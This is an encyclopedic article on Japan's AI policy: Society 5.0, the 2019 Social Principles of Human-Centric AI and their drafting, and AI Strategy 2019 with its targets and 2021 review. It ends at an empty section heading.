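# Japan's AI Strategy 2019, Society 5.0 and the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI

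## Society 5.0 and the problems it was meant to solve, 2016–2018

Society 5.0 is the Japanese government's name for a future society that joins digital and physical systems to grow the economy and solve social problems. The Cabinet adopted the idea in January 2016, and over the next six years the government built its artificial intelligence (AI) policy around it. The government set out this policy in several linked documents: the Artificial Intelligence Technology Strategy of March 2017, the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI of March 2019 (three values and seven principles, none of them binding), and AI Strategy 2019, published in June 2019 and revised in 2021 and 2022. The concern behind all of them is that Japan's old and shrinking population will leave too few workers. Its governments have looked to AI to do some of the work those missing workers would have done.

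### The Fifth Basic Plan

The Japanese government has set the direction of its science policy in five-year plans since 1996, under a 1995 law. The Fifth Science and Technology Basic Plan covers fiscal 2016 to 2020. The Cabinet adopted it on 22 January 2016 and it took effect on 1 April, according to *The 5th Japan's Science and Technology Basic Plan Summary* (Harayama and Takegami, 2016). Yuko Harayama was then an executive member of the council that drafted the plan.

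The drafters first called their goal a "super smart society". The Cabinet Office's *Report on The 5th Science and Technology Basic Plan* (2015), a version from the month before adoption, describes this as a society in which people get the goods and services they need, in the amount and at the time they need them, whatever their age, sex, region or language. The name "Society 5.0" places it after hunting and gathering (Society 1.0), farming (2.0), industry (3.0) and the information society (4.0).

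The drafters also considered foreign programmes, among them Germany's "Industry 4.0" and "Made in China 2025", which applied information technology to manufacturing. They wanted Japan to apply it to transport, health care, finance and public services as well, and they gave the falling birth rate and ageing population as the reason. The technical core of the idea was older than the plan. Japan's electronics firms, which would supply much of the equipment, had asked for such a policy before it had a name. Their association, JEITA (2020), recalls that in March 2015 it urged the government to promote systems that sense the physical world, analyse the data and control the world accordingly.

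### The demographic case

*The 5th Science and Technology Basic Plan* (Government of Japan, 2016) named energy, resources, food, an ageing population with a declining birth rate, and failing rural economies as the country's most pressing problems. It warned that rising social security costs and deteriorating infrastructure were becoming a major constraint on the economy and living standards.

In 2017 the National Institute of Population and Social Security Research, a government body, projected on medium assumptions that Japan's population would fall from 127 million in 2015 to 88 million by 2065. The share aged 65 or older would rise from 26.6% to 38.4%, and the number of people aged 15 to 64 would drop from 77 million to 45 million. Employers were already short of staff. In 2018 the labour ministry counted 1.61 job openings for every applicant, the highest annual figure since 1973. The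 ministry also calculated that long-term care would need 2.45 million workers by fiscal 2025, about 550,000 more than in 2016. In May 2018 the government estimated that spending on social security benefits would grow from 121 trillion yen that year to about 190 trillion in fiscal 2040.

As a share of the economy, the last figure rises only from 21.5% to about 24%, although it sounds the most alarming. The working-age population falls far more steeply, by roughly two fifths in fifty years. On these figures, Japan's main problem was a shortage of workers, and a technology that promised to replace or extend human labour looked like a direct remedy. The drafters also saw an export market, since other countries would age later and Japan could sell them the systems it had tested at home.

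### From sensor to service

The Cabinet Office's explanatory slides, *Society 5.0とは* ("What is Society 5.0?"), distinguish Society 4.0 from Society 5.0 by whether people or AI analyse the data. In Society 4.0, the information society, people search online databases and work out for themselves what to do with the information they find. In Society 5.0, sensors in physical space send data to cyberspace (networked computers), where AI analyses the accumulated data. The result comes back as information, as a suggestion to a person or as an instruction to a machine. A driver who used to search for a route becomes a passenger in a self-driving car, and a factory robot that needed an operator runs by itself. The plan aimed to apply this approach to whole sectors and let them exchange data.

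The Cabinet Office's *Examples of Creating New Value in the Fields of Healthcare and Caregiving* shows what this would mean for one person in long-term care. She wants to go on living alone and to know about an illness before it gets worse. In its companion slides, *新たな価値の事例* ("Examples of new value"), devices record her heart rate, breathing, temperature, blood pressure, blood sugar, weight and location. AI analyses these readings together with medical records and data on her surroundings, and she receives an early warning of illness. Clinics share her data, so her treatment does not depend on where she lives. A robot helps her about the house and talks to her, while other robots reduce the workload of care staff. Officials expected longer healthy lives, lower costs and relief from the shortage of workers.

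The slides give no cost, date or responsible body for any of these steps, which differ greatly in difficulty. The easier ones, monitoring and early warning, need software, sensors and agreements to share records. Automating lifting, washing and dressing would save more labour, because carers are scarcest for this physical work, but it requires a machine that can work safely around a frail person.

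The Cabinet Office's *Examples of Creating New Value in the Field of Agriculture* describes robot tractors, irrigation that adjusts automatically to the weather forecast, and self-driving vans that deliver the crop. A real trial in the town of Miyaki, in Saga prefecture, was more modest. Drones photographed the rice fields, AI found the pests in the pictures, and farmers treated only the affected spots. The Cabinet Office's review of the Fifth Plan reports that this spared farmers their inspection rounds and cut pesticide use without lowering the yield.

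The drafters knew they could not connect everything at once, so they chose eleven systems to develop first, including energy supply, road transport, disaster response, community care and the food chain. A common platform would then link these systems through shared data formats, interfaces and security technology. The drafters also foresaw the main new danger in this design, which is that a cyberattack can do physical harm once software controls physical things.

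### Criticism and replies

The most common complaint about Society 5.0 is that it is vague. In the Cabinet Office's *目指すべき Society 5.0 の姿* (2020), a paper on what Society 5.0 should look like, the secretariat conceded that ordinary people found the idea hard to picture and that few could explain from experience how it differed from Society 4.0. The Cabinet Office's awareness survey, *Society 5.0 認知度調査*, found that 12.9% of people up to their sixties had at least heard of the term in fiscal 2019, and 23.6% in fiscal 2021. In September 2025 the figure for people aged 16 to 89 was 27.6%, and only 3.8% felt able to explain the term to someone else, according to the Cabinet Office's *科学技術政策に係る国民の関心喚起と参画促進のための情報発信等の委託* (2026), a report on public engagement with science policy. The 2025 survey probably overstates awareness, because it drew equal numbers from each age group and young people, who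 know the term best, are a small part of Japan's population.

Companies adopted the technologies but mostly ignored the vision. For the Cabinet Office's review of the Fifth Plan, consultants searched the annual securities reports of 3,665 listed companies. Only 48 companies used the phrase "Society 5.0" or one of two near-equivalents between 2016 and July 2019, while nearly a quarter mentioned AI or the Internet of Things (networked sensors and devices) in 2018 alone. The term was more common among public bodies that depend on national policy, with 22 of the 47 prefectures including it in their general plans.

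A deeper objection is that Society 5.0 offers machines when Japan needs social change. The anthropologist Jennifer Robertson argued in *Robo Sapiens Japanicus* (2018) that Japanese governments had promoted robots as an alternative to immigrant labour and as a support for the conventional family, with its unequal division of housework and care. Much of her evidence predates Society 5.0 and concerns the government's 2007 programme Innovation 25, but Society 5.0 also includes household robots. James Wright, who studied robots in a Japanese care home for *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), found that they created extra work for staff, who had to move, set up and supervise them. He studied only one home and a few devices, but his findings bear directly on the physical half of the care example, on which the promise to save labour depends.

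The objection needs qualifying, because Japan was trying immigration as well as technology. In December 2018 the Diet, Japan's parliament, created a new visa for workers in sectors short of staff, including nursing care, and the government planned for up to 345,000 arrivals in five years. Critics can fairly say that the official picture of the future included only technology, since none of the plan's eleven systems concerns migration, wages in care work or the division of labour at home.

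Others worry about unequal care. A critic interviewed by the business publication Raconteur compared robotic nursing homes to conveyor-belt sushi, with human care for those who can pay and automated care for everyone else. In the government's survey of the public for the review, fears outweighed hopes for AI diagnosis and robotic surgery, even though the demographic argument was strongest in health care. People who had heard of Society 5.0 were more hopeful in every field. Information may reassure people, or technology enthusiasts may simply be more likely to know the term.

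Defenders reply that critics mistake the means for the end. The urban planner Atsushi Deguchi works with a joint laboratory of Hitachi and the University of Tokyo. Deguchi (2020), in *Habitat Innovation for Realizing Vision of "Society 5.0"*, argues that Society 5.0 is a set of ideas about the society that should follow the digital revolution, not just a science policy. The Cabinet Office secretariat went further in its 2020 paper. It wrote that Japanese firms had gained little from the information age because they had merely moved their old procedures onto computers, often on incompatible systems from rival vendors. Continuing this way would produce a "Society 4.5". Society 5.0 would require changes to business customs, laws and education, and perhaps even to the form of companies and families. It would also shift public services from repairing harm to preventing it, so that medicine, for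 example, would concentrate on keeping people from falling ill.

This answers the charge that officials believed in technology alone, but it does less to show which social reforms they had in mind. Most of the paper's concrete examples are technical, such as health sensors, self-driving vehicles and disaster forecasts. When the secretariat discussed a specific rule, it complained that excessive requirements, including ethical standards, often made personal data unusable in practice, and it called for a review. There it treated data protection mainly as a hindrance to the flow of data on which the loop depends.

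### The Sixth Basic Plan

The next plan, which the Cabinet adopted on 26 March 2021 for fiscal 2021 to 2025, repeated part of this self-criticism. The Cabinet Office's *Outline of the Science, Technology, and Innovation Basic Plan* criticized "digitalization for digitalization's sake", meaning making existing work more efficient without using the full power of the technology. It also called for the humanities and social sciences to contribute alongside the natural sciences. MEXT (2024), the ministry of education and science, lists what had happened since the previous plan: international rivalry over AI and quantum technology, leaks of technology, climate change and the COVID-19 pandemic, which sped up the other changes.

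The goal changed accordingly. The Cabinet Office's web page *Society 5.0* gives the old definition and then the new one, a society that is sustainable and resilient against unpredictable threats, keeps people safe, and lets each of them achieve well-being in their own way. The new definition omits economic growth, which was half of the original. The mechanism was the same but more ambitious, as planners would now build a digital copy of every element of society, redesign it in cyberspace and apply the result to the physical world. The vision was no easier to test, because neither resilience nor well-being had a threshold for success.

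### The first AI strategy and the bodies behind it

Society 5.0 touched almost every ministry, and no single ministry was in charge of AI. The Council for Science, Technology and Innovation, which took its present form in 2014 and is chaired by the prime minister, sets research priorities and drafts the Basic Plans, which the Cabinet approves. The Cabinet Office, which ranks above the ministries and coordinates them, provides the staff. The ministries hold most of the money and expertise. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) deals with networks and data, the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) with industry, and MEXT with universities and basic research.

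The Artificial Intelligence Technology Strategy Council, which the government formed on the instructions of Prime Minister Shinzo Abe, made the first attempt to join these efforts. Its strategy of March 2017 named four core areas: productivity; health, medical care and long-term care; mobility; and information security. The strategy's roadmap had three phases. Until about 2020, organisations would use AI separately within their own fields. In the following five to ten years, AI and data would come into general use across fields. After that, the fields would merge into one connected system, much like Society 5.0. In August 2018 the government added an action plan with goals and a timetable for each measure.

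A new strategy replaced it less than a year later. The official explanation, in the Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council's *AI Strategy 2019* (2019), is that competition had grown fiercer, above all from American and Chinese companies, innovations had defied earlier forecasts, and Japan had fallen behind. Ichikawa (2025) instead argues, in *Norms in New Technological Domains*, a paper for the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), that inconsistent structures within the government led the execution of the 2017 strategy astray. Only MIC and METI had any expertise in AI, and it was limited. The Cabinet Office, which had to write strategies for everyone, relied on officials lent by those two ministries for short periods.

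The two accounts are compatible but imply different remedies. Japan needed a bolder strategy if foreign competition was the cause, but if Ichikawa is right, such a strategy would meet the same difficulty as the old one, because staff on loan return to their home organizations and take their knowledge with them. The government partly changed the structure. In 2018 it began to issue an Integrated Innovation Strategy each year; the Cabinet Office's *Integrated Innovation Strategy 2023* (2023) describes a later edition as an action plan for carrying out the Basic Plan. It also created the Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council, under the chief cabinet secretary, to bring together the separate councils for science, information technology, health and other fields. The new council could settle disputes between ministries and formally adopt a common text, but it did not give the Cabinet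 Office its own AI specialists.

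## The Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, 2018–2019

In March 2019 the Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council adopted the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI as the position of the whole government. Outside experts, many of them from companies that made or used AI, had drafted the text, with Cabinet Office officials as their secretariat.

### The two councils

The Artificial Intelligence Technology Strategy Council set up a Review Council to begin drafting the principles. The group first met on 8 May 2018, according to the Cabinet Office minutes, *第1回 人間中心のＡＩ社会原則検討会議議事録* (2018), and held its eighth and last meeting on 13 December. Osamu Sudoh, a professor of information studies at the University of Tokyo, chaired it. His deputy, Hiroaki Kitano, ran Sony Computer Science Laboratories and led the AI task force of Keidanren, Japan's main business federation. On 15 February 2019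 officials re-established the group as the Council for Social Principles of Human-centric AI. They moved it under the Promotion Council, where ministers sit, so that the principles could become government policy.

Eleven of the 25 members held posts at companies, including Toyota, Hitachi, NEC, NTT Data and Yahoo Japan. Two of the eleven were also professors. Six more members came from universities, four from public research institutes and three from associations, including the Japan Medical Association. The remaining member was a partner in a law firm. No trade union, consumer organisation or human rights group had a seat.

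The councils published their minutes. *Analyzing the Discussion Process Leading to the Decision* (Maruyama, 2023) applies quantitative text analysis to the minutes of the eight 2018 sessions, using the topics of each session to trace how the principles developed. This method can show what members discussed, but their arguments better explain why they chose a particular wording. The most useful minutes are from 28 February 2019, when the re-established council went through the draft passage by passage. Members settled the last points by email.

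### Values, principles and addressees

The council began with three values. Dignity means people use AI as a tool, without depending on it too much and without others using it to control them. Diversity and inclusion means people of different backgrounds can each pursue their own well-being. Sustainability covers creating new businesses, narrowing social disparities and protecting the environment.

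To realise these values, Japan would have to become an "AI-Ready Society", in which people, companies and institutions have changed enough to benefit fully from AI. The council listed five areas of change: human potential, social systems, industrial structures, innovation systems and governance. Under human potential, for example, it wanted people to recognise that bias in data can come from statistics, social conditions and malicious users. Under governance, it wanted government, industry, universities and the public to identify problems together and to listen to people who struggle to make themselves heard.

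The council addressed the seven principles below to society at large and "especially state legislative and administrative bodies", but often did not specify who was responsible.

| Principle | What it asks | Of whom |
|---|---|---|
| Human-centric | Respect constitutional and international human rights; decide for oneself how to use AI; take responsibility for the results; avoid a digital divide | Developers, suppliers and users |
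| Education and literacy | Teach everyone the basics of AI, mathematics and data science, from early childhood to old age; understand how people might misuse AI | Policymakers, managers, educators and developers |
| Privacy | Protect personal data according to its sensitivity; give people a real part in managing their own data | Everyone who handles personal data, including the government |
| Security | Assess and reduce risks; avoid dependence on one or a few kinds of AI | "Society" |
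| Fair competition | Stop dominant countries and companies from collecting data unfairly; keep wealth and influence from concentrating | Nobody named |
| Fairness, accountability and transparency | Treat people without unjustified discrimination; explain when AI is in use, how it obtains and uses data, and what makes its results sound | Nobody named |
| Innovation | Work across borders and sectors; develop ways to test AI; share data and computing power; reform regulations that stand in the way | Universities, companies and the government |

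In the Cabinet Office's English text, only the instruction on regulatory reform names the government as the party that must act. Where the text says "society" must manage a risk, no particular person or institution is at fault if the risk goes unmanaged.

The Social Principles include a two-paragraph section on developers and operators. The council thought they should write and follow their own rules, based on the document's values and principles, and that countries should share such rules in a "non-regulatory, non-binding framework". The OECD's policy database still listed the Social Principles as active and non-binding in December 2025.

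### Why the council did not define AI

The council declined to define AI, explaining that researchers disagree about what it is and that companies usually build AI technologies into larger systems. It instead applied its principles to "highly complex information systems in general".

The banking association, the electronics association JEITA, Fujitsu and other commenters asked for a narrower definition of AI. Hiroshi Nakagawa, of the public research institute RIKEN, recalled at the February meeting how the broad wording had come about. An earlier draft had described AI as software that changes itself by learning from data in its environment. Another member, Hiroshi Maruyama of the AI company Preferred Networks, had objected that this would exclude programs that learn by playing against themselves, as DeepMind's Go program did. Kitano added that almost every advanced system would soon contain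 AI anyway. A member from the insurer Sompo suggested borrowing from the definition by the European Union's expert group. The published text cites that definition, but as an example of vagueness.

The broad scope was sensible for a statement of values, because it did not tie the principles to the methods of 2019. It also did little harm, since nobody would face a penalty based on whether their system counted as AI. When MIC, the communications ministry, drafted guidelines for AI developers in 2017, commenters feared that an undefined term would discourage ordinary software development. The ministry therefore defined AI software narrowly, as software that changes its own outputs or program by learning while in use.

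### What the consultation changed

Between 15 January and 14 February 2019 the Cabinet Office received 115 comments on the draft, 92 from ten organisations and 23 from eight individuals. The most active lobbyists included BSA, which represents large software companies. It supported the principles as a whole and made several requests, some of them jointly with others:

- BSA and the software company Salesforce suggested that the government consider appointing an official responsible for the ethical and humane use of AI. Officials noted the idea for future policy, and it is not in the final text.
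- BSA and an anonymous company objected that not every AI system makes the use of personal data riskier. The company contrasted a program that recommends novels with one that predicts loan defaults. The council added a sentence conceding the point.
- BSA proposed wording on safeguards for cases where AI does increase the risk of harm to individuals. The council accepted it.
- BSA and Fujitsu found the duty to explain AI decisions too prescriptive. The council kept the duty but made the explanation depend on the application as well as the situation.

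BSA therefore secured qualifications to the text that made the duties more proportionate, but it did not get any principle removed. Its one proposal for a new government post failed.

Members also resisted some attempts to weaken the text. One commenter wanted to soften a sentence saying that AI cannot always cope with rare events or deliberate attacks. Tomoyuki Higuchi, the head of the Institute of Statistical Mathematics, replied that the sentence was there to stop people from trusting AI beyond its abilities, and the warning stayed. Officials had also drafted a promise to open up government-held data. Members found it too sweeping, and it does not appear in the published version.

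Kitano's task force published Keidanren's own text, *AI Utilization Strategy* (2019), on 19 February, and Kitano presented it to the council nine days later. The strategy's five principles concern Society 5.0, diversity and inclusion, "AI-ready" institutions, trustworthy quality and public understanding. It also ranks companies on five levels. At the lowest level, a company outsources its computer systems without understanding AI. At the highest, all staff understand mathematics, data and AI, and data flows in real time.

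The shared vocabulary is unsurprising because several people sat on both bodies, but the emphasis differs. Keidanren called the use of AI an obligation for companies and for humankind, and Kitano told the council that discussions that start from dangers such as loss of privacy lead only to advice to stop. However, Keidanren was more practical about accidents, recommending better insurance and investigation of causes, neither of which the Social Principles mention.

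### How far the principles deal with risk

The council warned that people could become over-dependent on AI or use it to manipulate other people's decisions. It noted that AI can infer a person's politics, finances and tastes from their behaviour. It also discussed biased data, discrimination, cyberattacks and the danger of relying on a few kinds of AI. One respondent to the public consultation had raised a version of this last problem, fearing that many copies of one system might react at the same moment and throw society into disorder.

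The text does not sort these dangers into risk tiers, although its privacy principle does grade data by sensitivity. It also has no means of enforcement and contains nothing about AI systems that escape human control.

JEITA had asked the council to leave room for people to intervene, to restrain excessive automation. Officials drafted a clause under which systems should let people step in and decide, and pointed out that the EU draft had something similar, such as a stop button. Members rejected the clause. Nakagawa thought Europeans treated AI as a tool under full human control, whereas the Japanese council had in mind broad systems with which people would cooperate. Koichi Hori, a professor of engineering, cited research on avoiding aircraft collisions, in which AI often did better than people. Kitano argued that if a system had proved more reliable than a person, requiring a person's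 involvement would mean accepting worse results and, eventually, deaths.

This is a good argument against compulsory human review of a narrow task that a machine demonstrably does better, but a poor one against a stop button, which an operator would press only when the system went wrong. The final text requires people to decide how to use AI, but it does not require that they be able to stop it once it is running.

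MIC had covered this point in its draft guidelines of 2017. *Japan's Response to New Technologies* (Kozuka, 2018) lists their nine principles: collaboration, transparency, controllability, safety, security, privacy, ethics, user assistance and accountability. Under controllability, the ministry encouraged developers to test systems before use and to consider human supervision and countermeasures, including shutting a system down or disconnecting it from the network. Under transparency, it wanted developers to make it possible to check afterwards how a self-learning system had caused harm. One commenter complained that general AI, which could do many kinds of task, was far off and that rules for it might restrict research. The ministry answered that it was thinking mainly of existing specialised systems but also looking ahead to autonomous and general AI. These guidelines were also voluntary,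 so the voluntary status of the Social Principles does not explain why the council left control out of them.

The secretariat compared the council's draft with the one the EU expert group had published in December 2018 and found them broadly alike. The EU draft went further on how to carry out its principles. It called for designers to build in legal and ethical requirements from the start, named forms of redress such as compensation and apology, and included a checklist that developers could work through, which the Japanese draft did not have. The Japanese draft went into more detail on education and had principles on competition and innovation, which the EU draft lacked. The EU group published its final guidelines in April 2019, a month after Japan published its principles.

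### Influence on the OECD and the G20

The government wanted an international audience from the start. A prime minister's aide told the February meeting that Japan hoped to work with other countries ahead of the G20, the group of large economies it was chairing that year. Members had already promoted the draft abroad. Haruo Takeda of Hitachi presented it at a UNESCO forum in Morocco, where he said he preferred "human-oriented" to "human-centred", arguing that putting humans at the centre had damaged everything around them.

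Japan's campaign had begun in 2016, when it hosted a meeting of G7 communications ministers in Takamatsu. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications presented eight principles for developers in a handout, *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*. NBR's *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance*, a commentary from an American research institute, lists controllability among them. The ministers endorsed the proposal for an international discussion. In October 2017 the ministry and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, held an AI conference in Paris (Tsuchiya 2018). Sudoh and another council member, Susumu Hirano, then joined the OECD's expert group on AI and told it about the Japanese principles.

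The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications says that the Takamatsu meeting "triggered" the international debate. The dates are consistent with this claim. *AI事業者ガイドライン(第1.0版)について*, by the METI official Iino (2024), includes a timeline in which the Social Principles came out in March 2019 and the OECD recommendation in May. The G20's principles of June certainly drew on the OECD's, because the G20 (2019) said so in a footnote.

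None of this shows that a particular OECD clause came from Japan. For *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan* (2023), the anthropologist James Wright interviewed three experts who had served on the government's committees. All three said that the Japanese texts had influenced the OECD, but they were judging their own work. One of them also said that the council had written the Social Principles by comparing and combining existing international principles. Two texts drawn from the same sources would look alike even if neither had influenced the other.

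The wording of the G20 principles also suggests limits to Japan's influence. The principles call for safeguards such as "capacity for human determination", which is close to the idea that the Japanese council had just rejected. Competition, innovation and education, on which the Japanese text had most to add to the EU draft, appear mainly among the recommendations on national policy. The G20 "supports" the principles but only "takes note" of these recommendations. Japan can fairly claim that it helped put AI principles on the international agenda and that Japanese participants were present when others wrote them.

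### "Ethics-washing" and the case for soft law

Wright accuses the government of ethics-washing, or using ethical language to avoid regulation or reform. He traces this to 2014, when the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence faced protests over a journal cover that showed a robot as a young housemaid. The society set up an ethics committee, whose 2017 guidelines did not mention sexism. Several of the same experts later advised the government.

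Wright argues that Japanese policy treats ethics as something to add after engineers have developed a technology, so that the public will accept it. He also argues that the government values principles more for the prestige of leading international talks than for any effect on companies, and that imagining a future utopia lets officials overlook harm that is happening now. To illustrate the last point, he cites a calculation by Arisa Ema, a council member who studies science and society, that only 13.8% of the people who wrote the Social Principles were women. The published list appears to include four women among 25 members, or 16%, so she probably counted a slightly larger group.

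His best evidence concerns the second argument. One interviewee said the council discussed a principle against military AI, in keeping with the article of Japan's constitution that renounces war. Most members hesitated to put something so political in an official document, and the council dropped the idea to keep international agreement possible. This is one person's account, but it is consistent with the minutes, in which members repeatedly considered how a phrase would fit with American, European and Chinese policy.

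The charge of ignoring present harm is less convincing when applied to the Social Principles themselves, which mention social bias in data and discrimination by gender, race and age. Wright is more convincing when he says that they give nobody the means to correct these problems. His three interviews and his reading of policy papers show how officials and experts thought, but not whether companies behaved differently afterwards.

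In CSIS's *Japan's Approach to AI Regulation and Its Impact* (2023), Hiroki Habuka bases the case for soft law on the purpose of the principles. He argues that Japan meant to achieve dignity, inclusion and sustainability through AI, not to protect them by restricting it. Detailed rules, he says, would soon fall behind the technology and could stifle useful inventions. He therefore favors "agile governance", in which the government sets goals, publishes guidance and revises it often with companies and the public. Companies have reasons to take part, because some have had to abandon AI projects after public criticism even though they had not necessarily broken any rule.

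In 2021, a commenter told METI that nobody might read a guideline if companies would gain nothing by following it and lose nothing by ignoring it. METI replied in *「AI 原則実践のためのガバナンス・ガイドライン ver. 1.0」の意見募集に寄せられた御意見について* (2022) that AI was still developing and that its risks varied with use and design. It concluded that binding rules for all sectors were inappropriate for the time being, but that companies still needed to keep risks at a level acceptable to the people affected.

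Habuka's stronger answer is that Japan has binding laws for particular sectors alongside its voluntary principles. Large online marketplaces must disclose the main factors behind their search rankings, and firms that trade shares at high speed by algorithm must register and manage their risks. People harmed by AI can also sue. But he concedes that negligence is hard to prove when nobody can predict or explain a system's output, and that Japan's product liability law, which eases the victim's burden of proof, covers only physical objects. That law may therefore cover harm from a faulty robot but not from a faulty credit-scoring program.

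## AI Strategy 2019 and its revisions of 2021 and 2022

On 11 June 2019, three months after the Social Principles described the society Japan wanted, the Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council adopted AI Strategy 2019, which set out how to bring AI into schools, laboratories, companies and public services. Most of its sixty or so pages list measures, such as teaching data analysis in high schools and automating container cranes, usually with a deadline and the ministries responsible.

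### The bet on real-world industry

The drafters acknowledged that Japan had fallen behind the United States and China. Japanese researchers had been slow to exploit large data sets and computing power, and too little of their work reached practical use. Japan's economy had also shrunk relative to the rest of the world, so the country could no longer develop the full range of AI technology by itself. But they also recorded the more hopeful view that the competition to collect and use data outside the internet had only just begun.

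American and Chinese companies led the internet business, and AI Strategy 2019 left online shopping and social media for "future study". It concentrated on "real-world industry", sectors such as medicine, farming, logistics and manufacturing that create value through physical things and people as well as online. Japanese companies were still strong in these sectors, and nobody had yet systematically collected most of the information in them. Much of what happens on a hospital ward or a factory floor goes unrecorded, whereas a search engine records every query automatically.

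The strategy identified a risk in this plan. Profits were moving from equipment to the online services that connect it and analyse its data, so Japanese machines might end up as terminals for somebody else's service. The strategy therefore called for Japanese companies to build such services themselves. It also called for a common technical design to let systems in different sectors work together, but acknowledged that Japan had a critical shortage of engineers who could produce one.

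The strategy has four objectives:

- People: to train and attract the workforce best suited to the AI era, relative to population, of any country.
- Industry: to lead the world in applying AI to real-world industry.
- Technology systems: to develop technologies, and ways of running them, that help women, foreigners, older people and others take a full part in society.
- International networks: to lead in building networks for AI research, education and infrastructure.

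Three public research centres had the main scientific roles. RIKEN would work on theory, the communications institute NICT on translation, speech and models of the brain, and the industrial institute AIST on bringing AI into companies. One problem they shared was building AI that works with scarce, incomplete or inaccurate data, which is often all that physical industries can supply.

### Five priority areas

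The drafters chose where to apply AI first based on Japan's social problems. The Cabinet Office's *「AI戦略」（有識者提案）* (2019), an expert proposal from that March, had already listed many of these problems.

| Area | Problem | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Health, medical and long-term care | Rising social security costs; too few health and care workers | Good treatment and care everywhere, with less work for staff and a smaller burden on taxpayers |
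| Farming | A very old workforce | Almost all commercial farmers using data by 2025 |
| Disaster resilience | Worse disasters; ageing infrastructure and too few people to maintain it | New inspection technology in use by 20% of infrastructure managers by 2020 and all of them by 2030 |
| Transport and logistics | A shrinking workforce | No accidents caused by human error; more productive logistics |
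| Regional revitalisation | Ageing regions and pressure on local budgets | Smart cities that improve daily life, cost local governments less and can be sold abroad |

Most of these aims are hard to check. The Cabinet Office's *AI戦略2021の大目標と具体目標の一覧* (2022), a later list of all the goals, contains eight main goals for putting AI to use, and only the one for farming has a date.

The first infrastructure target had a different weakness. According to the Promotion Council's revised strategy, *ＡＩ戦略 2021* (2021), 35% of infrastructure managers were already using new inspection technology in March 2019, three months before the government adopted the target of 20% for 2020. The 2030 target is much more demanding.

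In June 2020 the government added manufacturing as a sixth priority area. It wanted AI to capture experienced workers' know-how before they retired, and it set a target for the small manufacturers it supported to increase their value added by at least 3% a year.

### How the drafters calculated the training targets

The education targets are the most precise part of the strategy. *ＡＩ戦略 2019（案）*, the science minister's summary (Hirai, 2019), shows them as a pyramid, to be achieved by 2025. At the bottom are all one million high school graduates each year, and above them all 500,000 graduates of universities and technical colleges. Both groups would learn the basics of mathematics, data science and AI. The next level is 250,000 people a year who can apply AI in their own field, and the top is 2,000 experts, including 100 of the highest level. The government also wanted to retrain a million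 working adults a year.

The two lowest levels are simply everyone who graduates. The footnotes explain the other figures:

- Retraining: the drafters wanted 25% of Japan's 60 million workers, or 15 million people, to learn the basics over ten years. New graduates would account for 5 million of them, which left 10 million, or 1 million a year.
- Applied skills: each university year group had about 160,000 students in science, engineering, agriculture and medicine. The drafters added about 30% of the 370,000 students in the humanities and social sciences, or 110,000. The total is 270,000, which they rounded down to 250,000.
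- Experts: Japan had about 6,000 companies with capital of at least 1 billion yen. Training 2,000 experts a year would supply one for each company every three years.
- Top experts: Japan had about 500 industries, so 100 people a year would supply one for each industry every five years.

The sums show how many people the government hoped to reach, but they do not forecast demand. AI Strategy 2019 does not explain the choice of a quarter of workers or 30% of humanities students. The number of large companies is also a weak guide to how many experts they would hire, since one company might need fifty and another none.

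In its detailed version, the retraining target is to give a million people a year "the opportunity" to learn, so the government could meet it by providing enough courses, even if few workers finished them.

The government had stronger means of influencing schools and universities. It planned to make a computing subject, Information I, compulsory in high schools by fiscal 2022 and to consider including it in the national university entrance examination from fiscal 2024. Universities that taught data science and AI would be more likely to receive subsidies, and the government would certify good courses so that employers could recognise them. For working adults, it relied mainly on vocational training, more courses and publicity for successful examples.

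### The productivity sum

The drafters suggested labour productivity as a measure of success for the industry objective. In 2017 an hour of work produced $47.5 in Japan, adjusted for differences in prices, compared with $72.0 in the United States, $69.8 in Germany and $67.8 in France. They wrote that Japan would need nominal productivity growth of more than 6% a year to catch up in about ten years.

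They did not show their working, but the figures allow a reconstruction. Growth of 6% a year for ten years multiplies output by about 1.79:

$47.5 × 1.06¹⁰ ≈ $85

That is well above the American figure for 2017, because the United States would be growing too. The Japanese text of 2021 makes this clear by referring to other countries' productivity "at that time". Japan would catch up at $85 only if American output per hour grew by about 1.7% a year:

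$72.0 × 1.017¹⁰ ≈ $85

If American productivity did not grow at all, Japan would need growth of about 4.2% a year. Nominal growth includes inflation, so rising prices could also account for part of the 6%.

The figure was meant to illustrate how radically Japanese industry would have to change and was not a commitment. The 2022 strategy omits it and updates the comparison with 2019 data, $47.6 an hour in Japan and $71.6 in the United States, but gives no growth rate or period for catching up.

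### The 2021 review

In June 2021 the government reviewed its progress. The Cabinet Office's *「ＡＩ戦略2019」の進捗状況及び「ＡＩ戦略2021」への見直し、並びに新ＡＩ戦略の策定について* (2021) counts the measures due by March 2021, the end of fiscal 2020.

| Field | Measures due | On schedule | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 63 | 58 | 92% |
| Research and development | 35 | 33 | 94% |
| Social implementation | 44 | 43 | 98% |
| Data infrastructure | 12 | 9 | 75% |
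| Digital government and small businesses | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| Ethics and other | 7 | 5 | 71% |
| Total | 171 | 154 | 90% |

The Promotion Council nevertheless concluded that people could not yet fully feel the effects in training, industrial competitiveness, inclusion or research. It noted that some effects would take time to appear.

Another reason is that the table counts a measure as on schedule if the ministry has done what it undertook to do, and many of the undertakings were to study a problem, publish guidance or run a trial. Social implementation, which means getting AI into everyday use, has the highest score in the table, yet according to the same review, many of the health and care measures were still at the study or trial stage. In farming, the government reported trials in 148 districts, but that figure does not show whether farmers needed fewer hours to grow the same crop.

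Measuring results would require different data. For a care robot, officials could compare the hours staff spend on each resident before and after its introduction, and track the same hours over the same period in homes without one. Without such comparisons, every ministry could complete its measures without showing whether carers had become less busy.

The count is still useful for finding delays. Digital government and support for small businesses had the lowest score, and the pandemic had just shown how much Japan's public administration still depended on paper.

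### Strategic Objective 0

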